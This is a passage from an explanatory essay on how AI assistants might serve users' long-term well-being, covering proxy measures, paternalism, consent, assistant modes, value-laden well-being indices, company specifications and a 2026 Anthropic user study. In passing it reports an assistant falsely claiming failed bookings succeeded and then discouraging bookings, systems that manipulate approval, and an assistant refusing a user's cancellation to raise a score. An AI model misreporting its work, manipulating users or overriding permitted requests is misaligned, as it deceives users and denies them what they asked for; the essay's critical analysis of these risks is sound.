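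This answer is correct but leaves out an advantage of approval over a fixed index. Ana can give a thumbs down for any reason, including one that nobody put on a list. If the assistant fills the evenings when she usually sees her sister, she can object, but an index of income, education and health would rise.

### Safeguards

An operator can keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. If an assistant trained on users' ratings improves those ratings while scores on a separate questionnaire get worse, the operator has a warning. The check weakens with use, because a developer who builds twenty versions and releases the one with the best questionnaire results is optimising for the questionnaire, though far less strongly than by training on it. Averages can also hide serious harm. If 2% of users each lose a full point of life satisfaction, the average falls by only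 0.02, so the operator has to look at vulnerable groups separately.

Using several measures at once makes it harder to raise them all without making the person better off, especially if the measures have different weaknesses. A system may be able to persuade Ana to report more satisfaction, but it can't get her through an exam by persuasion. The omitted-good theorem still applies, because it holds for any incomplete list. Adding Ana's evenings with her sister to the score fixes the ten-hour example, but any good still missing from the score remains at risk.

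Constraints reduce the pressure to raise the measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares reward design with employees' incentives, for which economists found something similar. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to pay a fixed wage than a bonus for the measurable part. In the ten-hour example, a rule that Ana always keeps at least two hours for her sister nearly eliminates her loss. The assistant cuts that time to exactly two hours, but the week is still worth 6.31, compared with 6.32 at best. Whoever writes the rule has to know about the sister, but not how much she matters compared with money.

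Forbidding one kind of bad behaviour may encourage another. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the damage. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

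A broader constraint would require the system to leave everything outside its score unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the score would then be a real gain, but they acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things. They also consider letting people revise the score over time. In the ten-hour example, once Ana has less than 2.5 hours with her sister, another hour together is worth more to Ana than another hour of anything else, so that is when to add time with her sister to the score. Regular revisions like this keep making the person better off, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often someone checks. An assistant that can cancel a course within a minute is too fast for this, unless it waits for Ana's answer before doing anything she can't easily undo.

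## When may an assistant put a person's long-term good above a present request?

When an assistant waits for Ana's answer before cancelling her course, it delays what she asked for in order to benefit her. This looks like mild paternalism, since paternalism means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for their own good. Whether it is paternalism depends on what counts as interfering and on whether she agreed to the wait.

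### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone who does a thing, or omits to do it, acts paternalistically towards a person if:

1. this interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
2. she has not consented to it;
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will make her better off, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

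The second condition also covers acts the person had no chance to refuse. If the assistant put off the cancellation until next month without telling Ana, she couldn't refuse the delay, but she wouldn't have consented to it either. The third condition is hard to apply to software, since it isn't clear that a program believes anything. We can apply it instead to the operator's reason for building in the behaviour. If the assistant holds back cancellations because schools pay the operator a commission on every student who stays, Ana is just as stuck, but the operator's motive is profit rather than her good.

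People who accept some paternalism disagree about how far it may go. Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure a person is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him, perhaps because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understands the danger, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes soft paternalism as allowing interference only with choices that are not substantially voluntary, which might also allow stopping a man who has read the warning sign but is very drunk.

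Another disagreement is whether to interfere only with a person's mistaken means or also with her ends. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist would stop only someone who jumps out of a window because he expects to float, since jumping would defeat his own purpose. A strong paternalist would also stop someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, even though he has made no mistake about the facts. If Ana wants to become a nurse and doesn't know that nursing schools require her course, keeping her on it would correct her means. If she knows this and would rather have the money, keeping her on it would replace her ends. An assistant that aims at an education score can easily replace her ends, because the score rises with schooling whether or not she cares about it.

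### From informing to acting otherwise

An assistant has several options between carrying out Ana's request and doing something else.

| What the assistant does | In Ana's case | When it becomes paternalistic |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells her about the refund deadline and plan C | When it hides or distorts facts to change her mind |
| Ask again | Asks her to confirm before it writes to the school | When it keeps asking after a firm answer |
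| Delay | Holds the message until tomorrow | When she hasn't agreed to the wait and can't skip it |
| Decline | Leaves her to write to the school herself | When she depends on its help or has a claim to it |
| Act otherwise | Suspends her enrolment instead of cancelling it | Immediately, unless she has agreed |

Informing people doesn't normally interfere with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a warning on a cigarette packet, which doesn't reduce any smoker's liberty. *Misconceptions about nudges* argues that warnings and reminders even make people better able to choose their own way. But wording affects choices too. Patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Any description of plan A will therefore influence Ana a little, though the assistant can reduce the effect by giving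 her both the positive and the negative version. Lying to her is much worse. If the assistant told her that the cancellation deadline had passed, she would still have all her options but would think that one of them was gone.

*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition than Dworkin's, under which interfering with someone's decision-making can be paternalistic even if she remains free to act. An assistant that asks "are you sure?" once guards against slips, but asking a fifth time would probably be paternalistic under this definition.

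Declining a request is harder to classify. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to a sibling with instructions to spend it for her benefit. She had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is doubtful that he interfered with her liberty. Ana may also have no claim to the assistant's help with this task. She has a stronger claim if the operator sold her an assistant that does what she asks, or if she can't easily do the task herself. London and Heidari add that using someone's dependence to make her give in can amount to coercion.

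### Mill's case against interference

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that "the sole end" that justifies interfering with someone's liberty of action is self-protection (quoted in Dworkin's *Paternalism*). Society may stop an adult from harming other people, but her own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with her.

Mill's first main argument is that outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong, because people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do. His second is that a person's way of arranging his life is best because it is "his own mode", even if some other way would be better in itself.

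Dworkin objects that the first argument can't support a nearly absolute rule, because interference sometimes does more good than harm. He finds the argument from free choice more promising, but thinks it still allows significant paternalism. Mill himself would not let people sell themselves into slavery, since that would destroy the freedom his rule protects.

Mill's first argument is somewhat weaker when an assistant has access to Ana's bank account, calendar and messages, because it may calculate her overtime pay after tax more accurately than she can. That access still doesn't reveal whether she dreads Thursdays. The second argument doesn't depend on how much anyone knows. If running her own life is part of what makes Ana's life good, then overriding her makes her life worse in that respect even when the assistant is right about everything else, and her table of income, education and health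 doesn't measure that loss.

### Better off by whose judgement?

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose arranging choices so that people are more likely to pick what is good for them, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. For example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism, although it may not meet Dworkin's first condition. They argue that nobody can avoid influencing choices altogether. A cafeteria, for instance, has to put some food at eye level. An assistant likewise has to list Ana's three plans in some order.

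Thaler and Sunstein's standard, which Sugden quotes, is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". But Ana may judge differently on a tired evening than at the weekend. Thaler and Sunstein say that bad decisions are the ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. So the relevant judgement seems to be the one Ana would make under those conditions.

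Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have a perfectly rational chooser inside them. They cite an experiment in which students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is mistaken.

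They then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and acting on that feeling breaks no rule of good reasoning. So he might choose whichever is at the front without making an error. If so, the manager can't learn what Joe "really" prefers by working out what SuperReasoner would do.

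The best reply is to drop the idea of an inner rational chooser and look for conflicts among the attitudes a person actually has. *The Econ within or the Econ above* discusses Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that her sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. We can say that her binges conflict with what she wants without supposing that there is a second, rational woman inside her. The paper develops this into an account of rationality as a fit between a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity.

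This reply gives an assistant less authority than it may seem to. Suppose Ana has said she wants to be a nurse, knows she needs a certain course to become one, and now asks the assistant to cancel it. Her attitudes conflict, but she could make them consistent either by staying on the course or by giving up her plan to be a nurse, and consistency alone doesn't favour either option. So the assistant has a good reason to point out the conflict, but not to resolve it for her.

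In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes cases where people have clear prior preferences, cases where they lack self-control, and cases where they would be content with more than one outcome or where the nudge itself shapes their later preferences. Ana's case could be of the third kind if she would be content a year from now whether she stays or leaves. For such cases, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. Ana could learn something useful about other people from either method, but neither supplies her own judgement.

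### The wrong train

London and Heidari give four tests for justified paternalism towards a competent adult and illustrate them with a case adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants the A train uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she boards a downtown train. Her friend steps in after her, grabs her hand and drags her off. She is upset until he tells her it was the wrong train.

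Interference of this kind is justified only if all four of these are true:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose if she made a well-informed, considered choice by her own values.
2. She doesn't know some fact that would lead her to make that choice.
3. Nobody can tell her in time for her to choose for herself.
4. The burden of the interference doesn't outweigh the risk of leaving her alone.

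The friend passes the tests. He knows where she wants to go, she hasn't noticed which train it is, the doors are about to close, and being pulled by the hand is a small imposition compared with a trip in the wrong direction. He would fail the fourth test if he injured her or stopped the whole train.

Suppose Ana's assistant refuses to cancel the course because her education score would fall. The refusal probably fails the first test, since the score doesn't show what she would choose on reflection. It might pass the second, because she may not know about the slower course. The burden would be light if she stayed enrolled for another day, but not if she lost a month of overtime. The refusal fails the third test regardless, because the assistant is already in a conversation with her and can tell her what she would lose by leaving. Once she understands that, the refusal fails the second test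 as well.

An assistant can meet the third test when it acts while its user is away. Suppose Ana schedules the cancellation for Friday noon and boards a long flight. On Friday morning the school announces that anyone who leaves this week must repay a year's fees. The assistant can't reach her, and she has told it several times that she can't afford new debts. If it held the message until she landed, she would lose one shift at most. This case is very close to the wrong train example, and the assistant should wait and then explain why. Cars that brake automatically when a driver is distracted, one of London and Heidari's examples, also act when there is no time to explain.

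London and Heidari expect that an assistant will rarely have good reason to put a person's long-term good above a present request, and they don't recommend designing AI systems to act paternalistically. Helpers tend to be too sure they know what someone else values. For example, a daughter who puts her mother's safety first may install a monitoring device when her mother would rather have privacy.

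Their tests also don't justify overriding someone at the moment she decides because she is present-biased. A person who planned on Sunday to attend a class and refuses to go on Thursday may know all the facts, in which case the second test isn't met. If the assistant has any right to resist her on Thursday, that right needs a different justification.

### When a person's values change

The wrong-train case is easy partly because the woman wants to go uptown both before and after her friend grabs her. London and Heidari's model leaves out changes in values, and they refer readers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew on that subject.

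L. A. Paul explains the difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she could only learn by having them, and also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what being a mother will be like for her, and afterwards she may judge her life by different standards. London and Heidari's first test depends on what she would choose if she were well informed, but she can't have some of the relevant information until she has chosen. An evening course usually changes a person less, though education can change people's ambitions considerably.

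In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that someone facing such a choice should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers and no past selves. Present Ana values plan A at 8 and plan B at 5. If she leaves the course, her later self will value plan A at 7. If she stays, her later self will have come to love studying and will value plan B at 9. Let w be the weight of her present self, with the rest going to whichever later self the plan produces:

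value of plan A = 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w

value of plan B = 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

The two plans are equal when w, the weight given to her present self, is 0.4. Plan B is better if w is lower, and plan A is better if it is higher. An assistant that chose the weight would therefore be choosing the plan.

Even if Ana later thanked the assistant for overruling her, as paternalists often say people will, her gratitude wouldn't show that it had been right, because she would be fairly happy with either plan once she had lived it. The assistant would also have helped make her the person who thanked it, a little like the system that turned Bob into a believer and then earned his approval.

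Pettigrew asks how someone should weigh her own selves when she decides. Who should do the weighing is a separate question, and the obvious candidate is present Ana. She is the only one of these selves anyone can consult, and she can take her later selves into account if she wants to. The assistant can help by telling her what people who finished the course, and people who left it, say about it several years later.

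### Limits a person sets in advance

Present Ana can also give instructions for later. London and Heidari describe software that someone installs before a night out to stop herself sending messages she would regret, perhaps by requiring her to solve a simple but fiddly maths problem first. They also imagine an older man who, while thinking calmly about how fraudsters work, tells an AI system to disconnect scam calls and to block gift-card purchases after a suspicious message. They consider such systems permissible mainly because the person sets them up herself to prevent specific behaviour she can foresee, and because the restriction is limited in time and extent.

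Few people object to an assistant resisting a request when the person has consented to this, because the usual objections mostly don't apply. Her consent means that Dworkin's second condition for paternalism arguably isn't met. The standard is her own, so nobody has to find an inner rational chooser or guess at her values. And since she knows about the arrangement, nobody is secretly manipulating her. The encyclopedia entry mentions a weaker idea, that some paternalism is justified because everyone would agree to it if suitably informed. For instance, people who know that they neglect the future might agree to a seat belt law. Actual agreement is much better evidence than hypothetical agreement, and an assistant can get it by asking.

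But on Thursday evening Ana withdraws her consent, and it isn't obvious why Sunday's instruction should prevail. She may have a fever, which on Sunday she would have accepted as a reason to stay at home. A small obstacle handles this better than a complete block, because it keeps her from skipping when she is mildly reluctant but still lets her skip when she has a strong reason. In the earlier example, the benefit counts for 6 on the day and the effort for 7, so going is worth −1 and she stays at home, which is worth 0. Suppose that on Sunday she arranged for skipping to involve 2 units of inconvenience, such as a walk round the block before the assistant will accept the cancellation. Skipping is now worth −2, so she goes. If a fever doubles the effort to 14, going is worth 6 − 14 = −8, so she accepts the inconvenience and stays in bed.

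Advance instructions have less authority over long periods. Ana probably wants much the same things from life on Sunday and on Thursday, but gives the present more weight when the effort is close. At forty she may want very different things from what she wanted at twenty. If she had told an assistant at twenty never to let her leave nursing, following that instruction now would give her younger self power over someone with different values. Mill's argument against enforcing contracts to sell oneself into slavery supports the same conclusion. A sensible advance limit has an end date, and the person can cancel it through a process slow enough to outlast a passing mood.

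### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson and colleagues want users to choose among three roles for the assistant: a concierge, which does as it is told; a collaborator, which thinks with the user; and a coach, which challenges her. Users should be able to opt into at least one mode that aims at long-term well-being. Whenever the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user should be able to overrule it, change the goal or switch modes.

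The coach would respond in steps. If someone kept asking for reassurance, it could slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different mode, before moving on to firmer suggestions or outside support. This way, the coach would neither do everything it is told nor flatly refuse, and it could still inform users and ask them questions, which raises few objections. Users can also catch the coach's mistakes if it gives its reasons. If it says that Ana should stay because she wants to be a nurse, she can reply that she gave up that idea in March.

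Choosing a mode still gives much vaguer consent than an instruction about Thursday's class. Someone who selects "coach" has agreed to hear objections, but not to let the assistant hold back her messages or move her money. Anderson and colleagues mainly discuss emotional support and advice, where a user can override the assistant by ignoring it. When an assistant controls the accounts, the same system that objected has to carry out the override. She can then really override it only if it acts promptly once she insists, and if she can also reach the school or the bank without it.

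Anderson and colleagues admit that opting in "does not remove all paternalism", because defaults, labels and the design of the interface still steer people. Automatic enrolment raises pension saving largely because people tend to leave settings alone, and many users would probably keep whichever mode was preselected. The names also matter, because "concierge" suggests a good hotel and "coach" suggests effort. People who rate flattering replies higher may also be the least likely to choose a mode that challenges them, so the users who would benefit most may never try it.

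One proposal is to audit an operator's choice of defaults. An operator could also have no default and make each new user pick a mode, though it would still have to list the modes in some order, which could affect what people pick. Or it could keep a default and explain its purpose. Disclosing a default need not make it useless. The encyclopedia entry reports a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about the default did not weaken its effect. So a disclosed default still steers users, and a notice in the settings doesn't make the result their own decision.

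### One adviser for millions of people

Unlike the friend on the platform, who knew one woman and made one decision, an operator writes a rule and applies it to everyone who makes a similar request.

In an invented example, 1,000 users ask to cancel courses, and 20 of them would change their minds if they knew the facts. The operator's software flags 18 of these 20, but it also flags 98 of the 980 who mean what they say. This 10% error rate may be optimistic for software that has to guess what people value. If the assistant refuses all 116 flagged requests, it blocks 98 people to help 18. If it tells all 116 the relevant facts, 98 people lose a few seconds and the other 18 can change their minds. So even quite accurate software can justify a warning without justifying a refusal. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when it interferes with more people than it protects, as any general rule for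 an assistant is likely to do.

Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month. If one widely used assistant nudged everybody towards the same idea of a good life, there would also be less variety in how people live, even if each piece of advice were reasonable on its own. Mill valued this variety, which he called experiments in living, because people learn from seeing others live differently.

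An assistant may hold years of someone's messages, purchases and sleep data. This could help it pass London and Heidari's first test, since it might have more information about her habits than most of her friends do. But she can't easily see which of these facts it used, or which it left out when it described her options. Laukkonen and colleagues warn about systems with hidden normative beliefs that push users towards a narrow set of values and present this as benevolent. They contrast this with guidance that the user has authorised to help her act in line with her own higher goals.

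The operator usually has money at stake as well. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward further conversation even when less would be better for the user. A coach that asks Ana to check in every evening may be helping her to persist or helping the operator to keep a subscriber. London and Heidari would call helping her persist paternalism if she hadn't consented, and they would call keeping her subscribed exploitation, because it serves someone else's material advantage. Because Ana sees the same message in both cases, Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is trained to achieve. Auditors could then at least compare that aim with the mode's behaviour.

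Doctors and lawyers also have financial interests, and some serve thousands of people, but a court or professional body can enforce the duties they owe each client, and they can lose their licence. An assistant is not licensed, and its operator's duties to Ana depend largely on general consumer law and a contract the operator wrote. The operator could choose to accept more duties, for instance by letting Ana read a record of every request the assistant delayed or declined, and by compensating her when the assistant was wrong. Without such duties, the assistant has less justification than a doctor for acting on its own view of what is good for her, and even a doctor generally needs the patient's consent.

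## Does the operator's choice of measure hide a value judgement?

An operator that promises to look after Ana's long-term good has to decide what her good consists of, and it usually does so before she starts using the assistant. Suppose it tells users that its assistant favours whichever plan does best on income, education and health. Somebody has to choose how to combine those scores before they can be used to rank Ana's three plans, so the standard is less factual than it sounds, even if every score in her table is accurate.

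### Three rules and three winners

Here are the results of three rules applied to Ana's invented scores.

| Rule | A: cancel the course and work | B: keep the course | C: half the overtime and a slower course | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.617 | B, C, A |
| Geometric mean | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.616 | C, B, A |
| Average with income at 0.6 and the others at 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.63 | A, C, B |

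For plan A, the three calculations are

(0.90 + 0.30 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.567

(0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50)^(1/3) = 0.513

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70

The facts are the same in every row, but each plan ranks first under one of the rules. Each rule is reasonable. People with no reason to favour one dimension often weight them equally, UNDP uses a geometric mean for the Human Development Index, and someone who is behind on her rent could sensibly give income more than half the weight.

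Even a modest change in the weights can change the winner. Let w be the weight on income, and split the rest equally between education and health. The weighted averages are then

plan A = 0.40 + 0.50w

plan B = 0.75 − 0.35w

plan C = 0.60 + 0.05w

Plan B scores highest when w, the weight on income, is below 0.375, plan C when it is between 0.375 and 0.444, and plan A when it is above 0.444. With equal weights, w is 0.333, and the system would advise Ana to stay on the course. If the operator raised w to 0.45, the system would advise her to leave it, and she would see the advice but not the weights behind it.

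### Choices that come before the weights

The operator also has to choose which columns to include. If the operator has no good data on education and leaves it out, the average of income and health is 0.70 for plan A, 0.625 for C and 0.50 for B. Leaving a column out gives it a weight of zero, though few people would describe it that way.

The scale can change the result even when the weights stay equal. Suppose the operator rescales income so that the lowest of the three plans scores 0 and the highest 1, as is common when a quantity has no natural maximum. Income then scores 1 for plan A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. With equal weights, the averages are 0.600 for A, 0.567 for C and 0.500 for B, so plan A wins. The rescaling has doubled the differences between the plans' income scores, which affects the ranking just as doubling income's weight would. The operator could still truthfully tell Ana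 that it weights the three dimensions equally.

An operator who chooses a formula is also judging what a good life looks like. The geometric mean favours balanced lives over lopsided ones. Many people would agree with that, but a young pianist who practises ten hours a day might not. Setting a threshold is a value judgement too, and a capability floor of 0.50 would rule out every plan except C.

Even an operator that cares only about Ana's income has to choose the period over which to count it. Suppose she could earn $400 a month in overtime, but only for the next year, while finishing the course would take a year and raise her pay by $250 a month after that. (These figures are invented too.) She would be $1,800 better off under plan A after two years, but $1,200 better off under plan B after three.

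The shortest period over which an operator could measure well-being is a single conversation. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) describes Anthropic's finding that people often expressed more positive sentiment as their conversations with Claude went on. An operator that stopped measuring at the last message could record this as a gain in well-being, whatever happened the next day.

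Finally, the operator has to decide which source to use. Ana's health score could come from a watch that records her sleep, from her doctor's files or from her own rating. If the watch shows eight hours of sleep and Ana says she is exhausted, the operator's choice determines whether the assistant acts on the watch's data or on what Ana says.

### Mixed claims

Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls the resulting kind of statement a *mixed claim*. This is an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgement. The judgement can be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person). One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this with surveys and stress hormones, but only after deciding what well-being is. "Keeping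 the course would raise Ana's well-being" is also a mixed claim.

The definition of well-being limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova points out that a researcher who uses life-satisfaction questionnaires can never find that someone who complains constantly is doing well. If researchers measure only pleasant and unpleasant feelings, they can never find that a tortured artist is doing well, however strongly she endorses her life.

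She describes two dangers. *Imposition* happens when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. *Inattention* happens when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" An economist who believes this will not think his method needs defending. An engineer who treats "the well-being score" as simply a fact about the user makes the same mistake.

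Alexandrova rejects the common proposal to keep science free of values by leaving facts to scientists and values to philosophers or voters, partly because some value judgements come up after the research has begun. Researchers who study children have to decide what counts as healthy involvement by a parent, and economists who rely on preferences have to decide which preferences are "clean" enough to count. She also thinks scientists learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they had seen what happened to orphans in institutions.

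She therefore keeps mixed claims and proposes three rules for making them objective. She calls a claim "objective" if its value judgements have been through a fair and open process. This differs from the two senses of the word that apply to theories and indicators.

Her first rule is to bring the value judgements into the open, which means stating what well-being is supposed to be as well as listing the indicators. She criticises indices of child well-being that combine infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance without any account of what these measures indicate. An operator that published Ana's three columns and their weights but couldn't explain why it chose those three would have the same problem.

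Her second rule is to check whether a conclusion holds under every serious theory of value, because then nobody has to settle which theory is right. Ana's table contains such a conclusion. Plan C is halfway between A and B on income and education, and it equals the better of the two on health. Its weighted average is therefore never lower than both of the others, whatever the weights, and the same is true of its geometric mean. An operator can say that plan C is never the worst of the three on these scores without deciding how much pay is worth a term of study, but it can't name a best plan without making that kind of decision.

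Alexandrova's example of a conclusion that depends on the measure comes from a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that above a certain income, people with more money rated their lives more highly but did not feel better day to day. The example has weakened since she wrote. In 2023 Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers reported that feelings keep improving with income for most people and level off only among the unhappiest. Conflicts between measures can shrink as the data improve, so they are worth rechecking from time to time.

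When a conclusion depends on contested values, the third rule is to consult the people concerned, including those whose well-being is at stake. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the legitimacy of the science depends on openness, inclusion and attention to conflicts of values, not on getting well-being "right". That standard is attractive for public statistics, where a government needs one measure for everyone. It protects Ana less, because even an open process can produce a measure that is wrong about her.

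### Can an expert measure be neutral enough?

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, argues that scientists can avoid both dangers with an older, simpler method from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. They tie each finding to a definition, as in "if well-being means life satisfaction, then happiness doesn't always lead to well-being". Anyone can accept that sentence, even a hedonist who rejects the definition. The method avoids inattention because the definition stays in view, and imposition because the scientist never claims that the definition is the best one.

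Peters also doubts that choosing a definition must reflect the researcher's own values. A researcher might use the definition that most people in a community accept, report how many accept it, or study a definition simply because nobody has tried it yet. He also sees no reason why dividing the work between scientists and philosophers would waste what scientists know about values, since philosophers who do their job properly will ask the scientists.

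Other researchers would leave much of the philosophy aside. *Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* describes a group, including the economist Richard Layard, that wants to base the field on "direct measures" of well-being and concentrate on what raises and lowers them. Medicine offers some support for this approach. Doctors treat high blood pressure without agreeing on a theory of the good life, because it raises the risk of stroke, which is bad on practically every theory.

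In many cases, expert measures are neutral enough. If Ana were sleeping four hours a night, a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist could all tell the assistant to mention it. Alexandrova would agree, since her second rule allows for such cases. Her disagreement with Peters is also narrower than it appears, because he grants that scientists often fail to make their definitions explicit and thinks she is right to point this out.

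But Peters's method is difficult to apply to an assistant that acts. "If well-being is the equal-weight average, plan B is best for Ana" is a neutral statement, which an economist can publish without endorsing the definition. The assistant has to either send a message to the school or not, and neither action is conditional on a definition. If it keeps her enrolled because plan B has the highest average, it has acted as though the definition were correct.

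The method works well when the assistant only gives advice. It could tell Ana that plan B comes out ahead if pay, study and health matter equally to her, and that plan A comes out ahead if pay matters about as much as the other two together. She would then supply the value judgement herself. (At exactly half the weight for income, plan A scores 0.65, plan C 0.625 and plan B 0.575.)

Peters treats imposition as partly separate from objectivity. He writes that if a small elite studied only an obscure theory of well-being, there could be valid moral objections, but the findings might be perfectly objective. This view is consistent but doesn't help the operator much. If the operator's assistant works towards a goal Ana would reject, she has a complaint whether or not philosophers call the fault a lack of objectivity.

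### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they pursue

Large AI companies do not publish a formula like the ones applied to Ana. They describe what they want in prose.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic wants Claude to give appropriate weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so if someone asks for a piece of code, Claude need not teach her to write it unless she has said she wants to learn. Anthropic also regards paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When someone asks about a legal activity that endangers only her, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her autonomy.

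OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), sets out how its models should behave. It contains some rules that users and developers can't override and many defaults that they can, because OpenAI believes the defaults are often helpful but won't suit everyone. Under the October 2025 version, if a conversation may conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. Another passage discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. In describing the framework, OpenAI has also said that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda.

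The two companies take fairly similar positions on dependence and paternalism. Under either approach, an assistant would probably tell Ana what she might lose by cancelling the course, then cancel it if she still wanted to. This makes the choice of measure less dangerous, because an assistant that was wrong about what is good for her would make an unnecessary remark rather than a decision she didn't want.

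Judging what is good for Ana still requires someone, or something, to decide how much weight is "appropriate", what a person would endorse "on reflection" and which of her goals are the broader ones. The companies leave most of this to the trained model, and therefore to the people and models that graded its answers. A critic can read the weights in an index, but nobody has written down the weights in a trained model's judgements. A critic could estimate them by giving the assistant several hundred versions of Ana's plans, varying the pay and the schooling, and recording where its advice changes. Ravallion similarly worked out the implied price of a year of life in the Human Development Index, although he had the formula.

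Neither document includes a way to measure whether users' lives go better. OpenAI came closest in an August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for. It said it wanted to help people thrive in the ways they choose, and that it cared less about time spent than about whether users left having done what they came for. It said it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found the product useful.

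Like the social media platforms that tracked return visits, OpenAI can't tell from this figure who benefits and who comes back out of compulsion. OpenAI would also want to raise the figure for financial reasons, even if the figure were unrelated to anyone's well-being. Anthropic has warned that companies' business incentives could lead AI systems to exploit people's emotions for engagement or revenue.

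OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to know what trade-offs the company's models embody so that they can question those trade-offs. That is a good standard, and these documents meet it least well on long-term well-being. A user can find out that the model will respect her decision, but not what would lead it to classify that decision as bad for her.

### Anthropic's study of December 2026

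On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a study of well-being among its users. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic*, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and combined their answers with data from their accounts and with interviews that an AI tool conducted. The survey covered life satisfaction, how capable people felt, how well they knew themselves, and their relationships.

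The study doesn't say whether life with Claude got better or worse, because the answer depends on which result one looks at.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | No significant change in six months |
| Relationships and self-knowledge | No significant change |
| Feeling capable, all ages | Down from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Feeling capable, ages 18 to 24 | Down by 0.27 |
| Skills mentioned in interviews, all ages | 80% named one that had improved or was new; 15% named one that had got worse |
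| Skills that had got worse, by age | Named by 25% of those aged 18 to 24 and 7% of those aged 45 or over |

A company that tracked only life satisfaction would report no change. If it averaged the four areas on a common scale and only one had changed, the overall fall of 0.09 in that area would appear as a fall of about 0.02. To its credit, Anthropic reported the areas separately and drew attention to the young adults.

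This evidence doesn't support blaming Claude for the fall in how competent people felt. *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (Anews, 2026) reports no sign that changes in use explained it. People who used Claude more felt, if anything, slightly more capable, though that result didn't survive the strictest statistical correction. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, and beginners tend to feel less competent.

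The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It was observational, so it can't show whether AI use affects well-being or well-being affects AI use, and it had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. The company wrote the questions and had not validated them. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and paying customers were over-represented. Only 28% completed the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them had cut down because Claude wasn't helping them, the September figures would leave them out.

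HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that people who said they had lost a skill did not rate their capabilities any lower than others did. The researchers suspect that many now include what they can do with AI's help when judging how capable they are.

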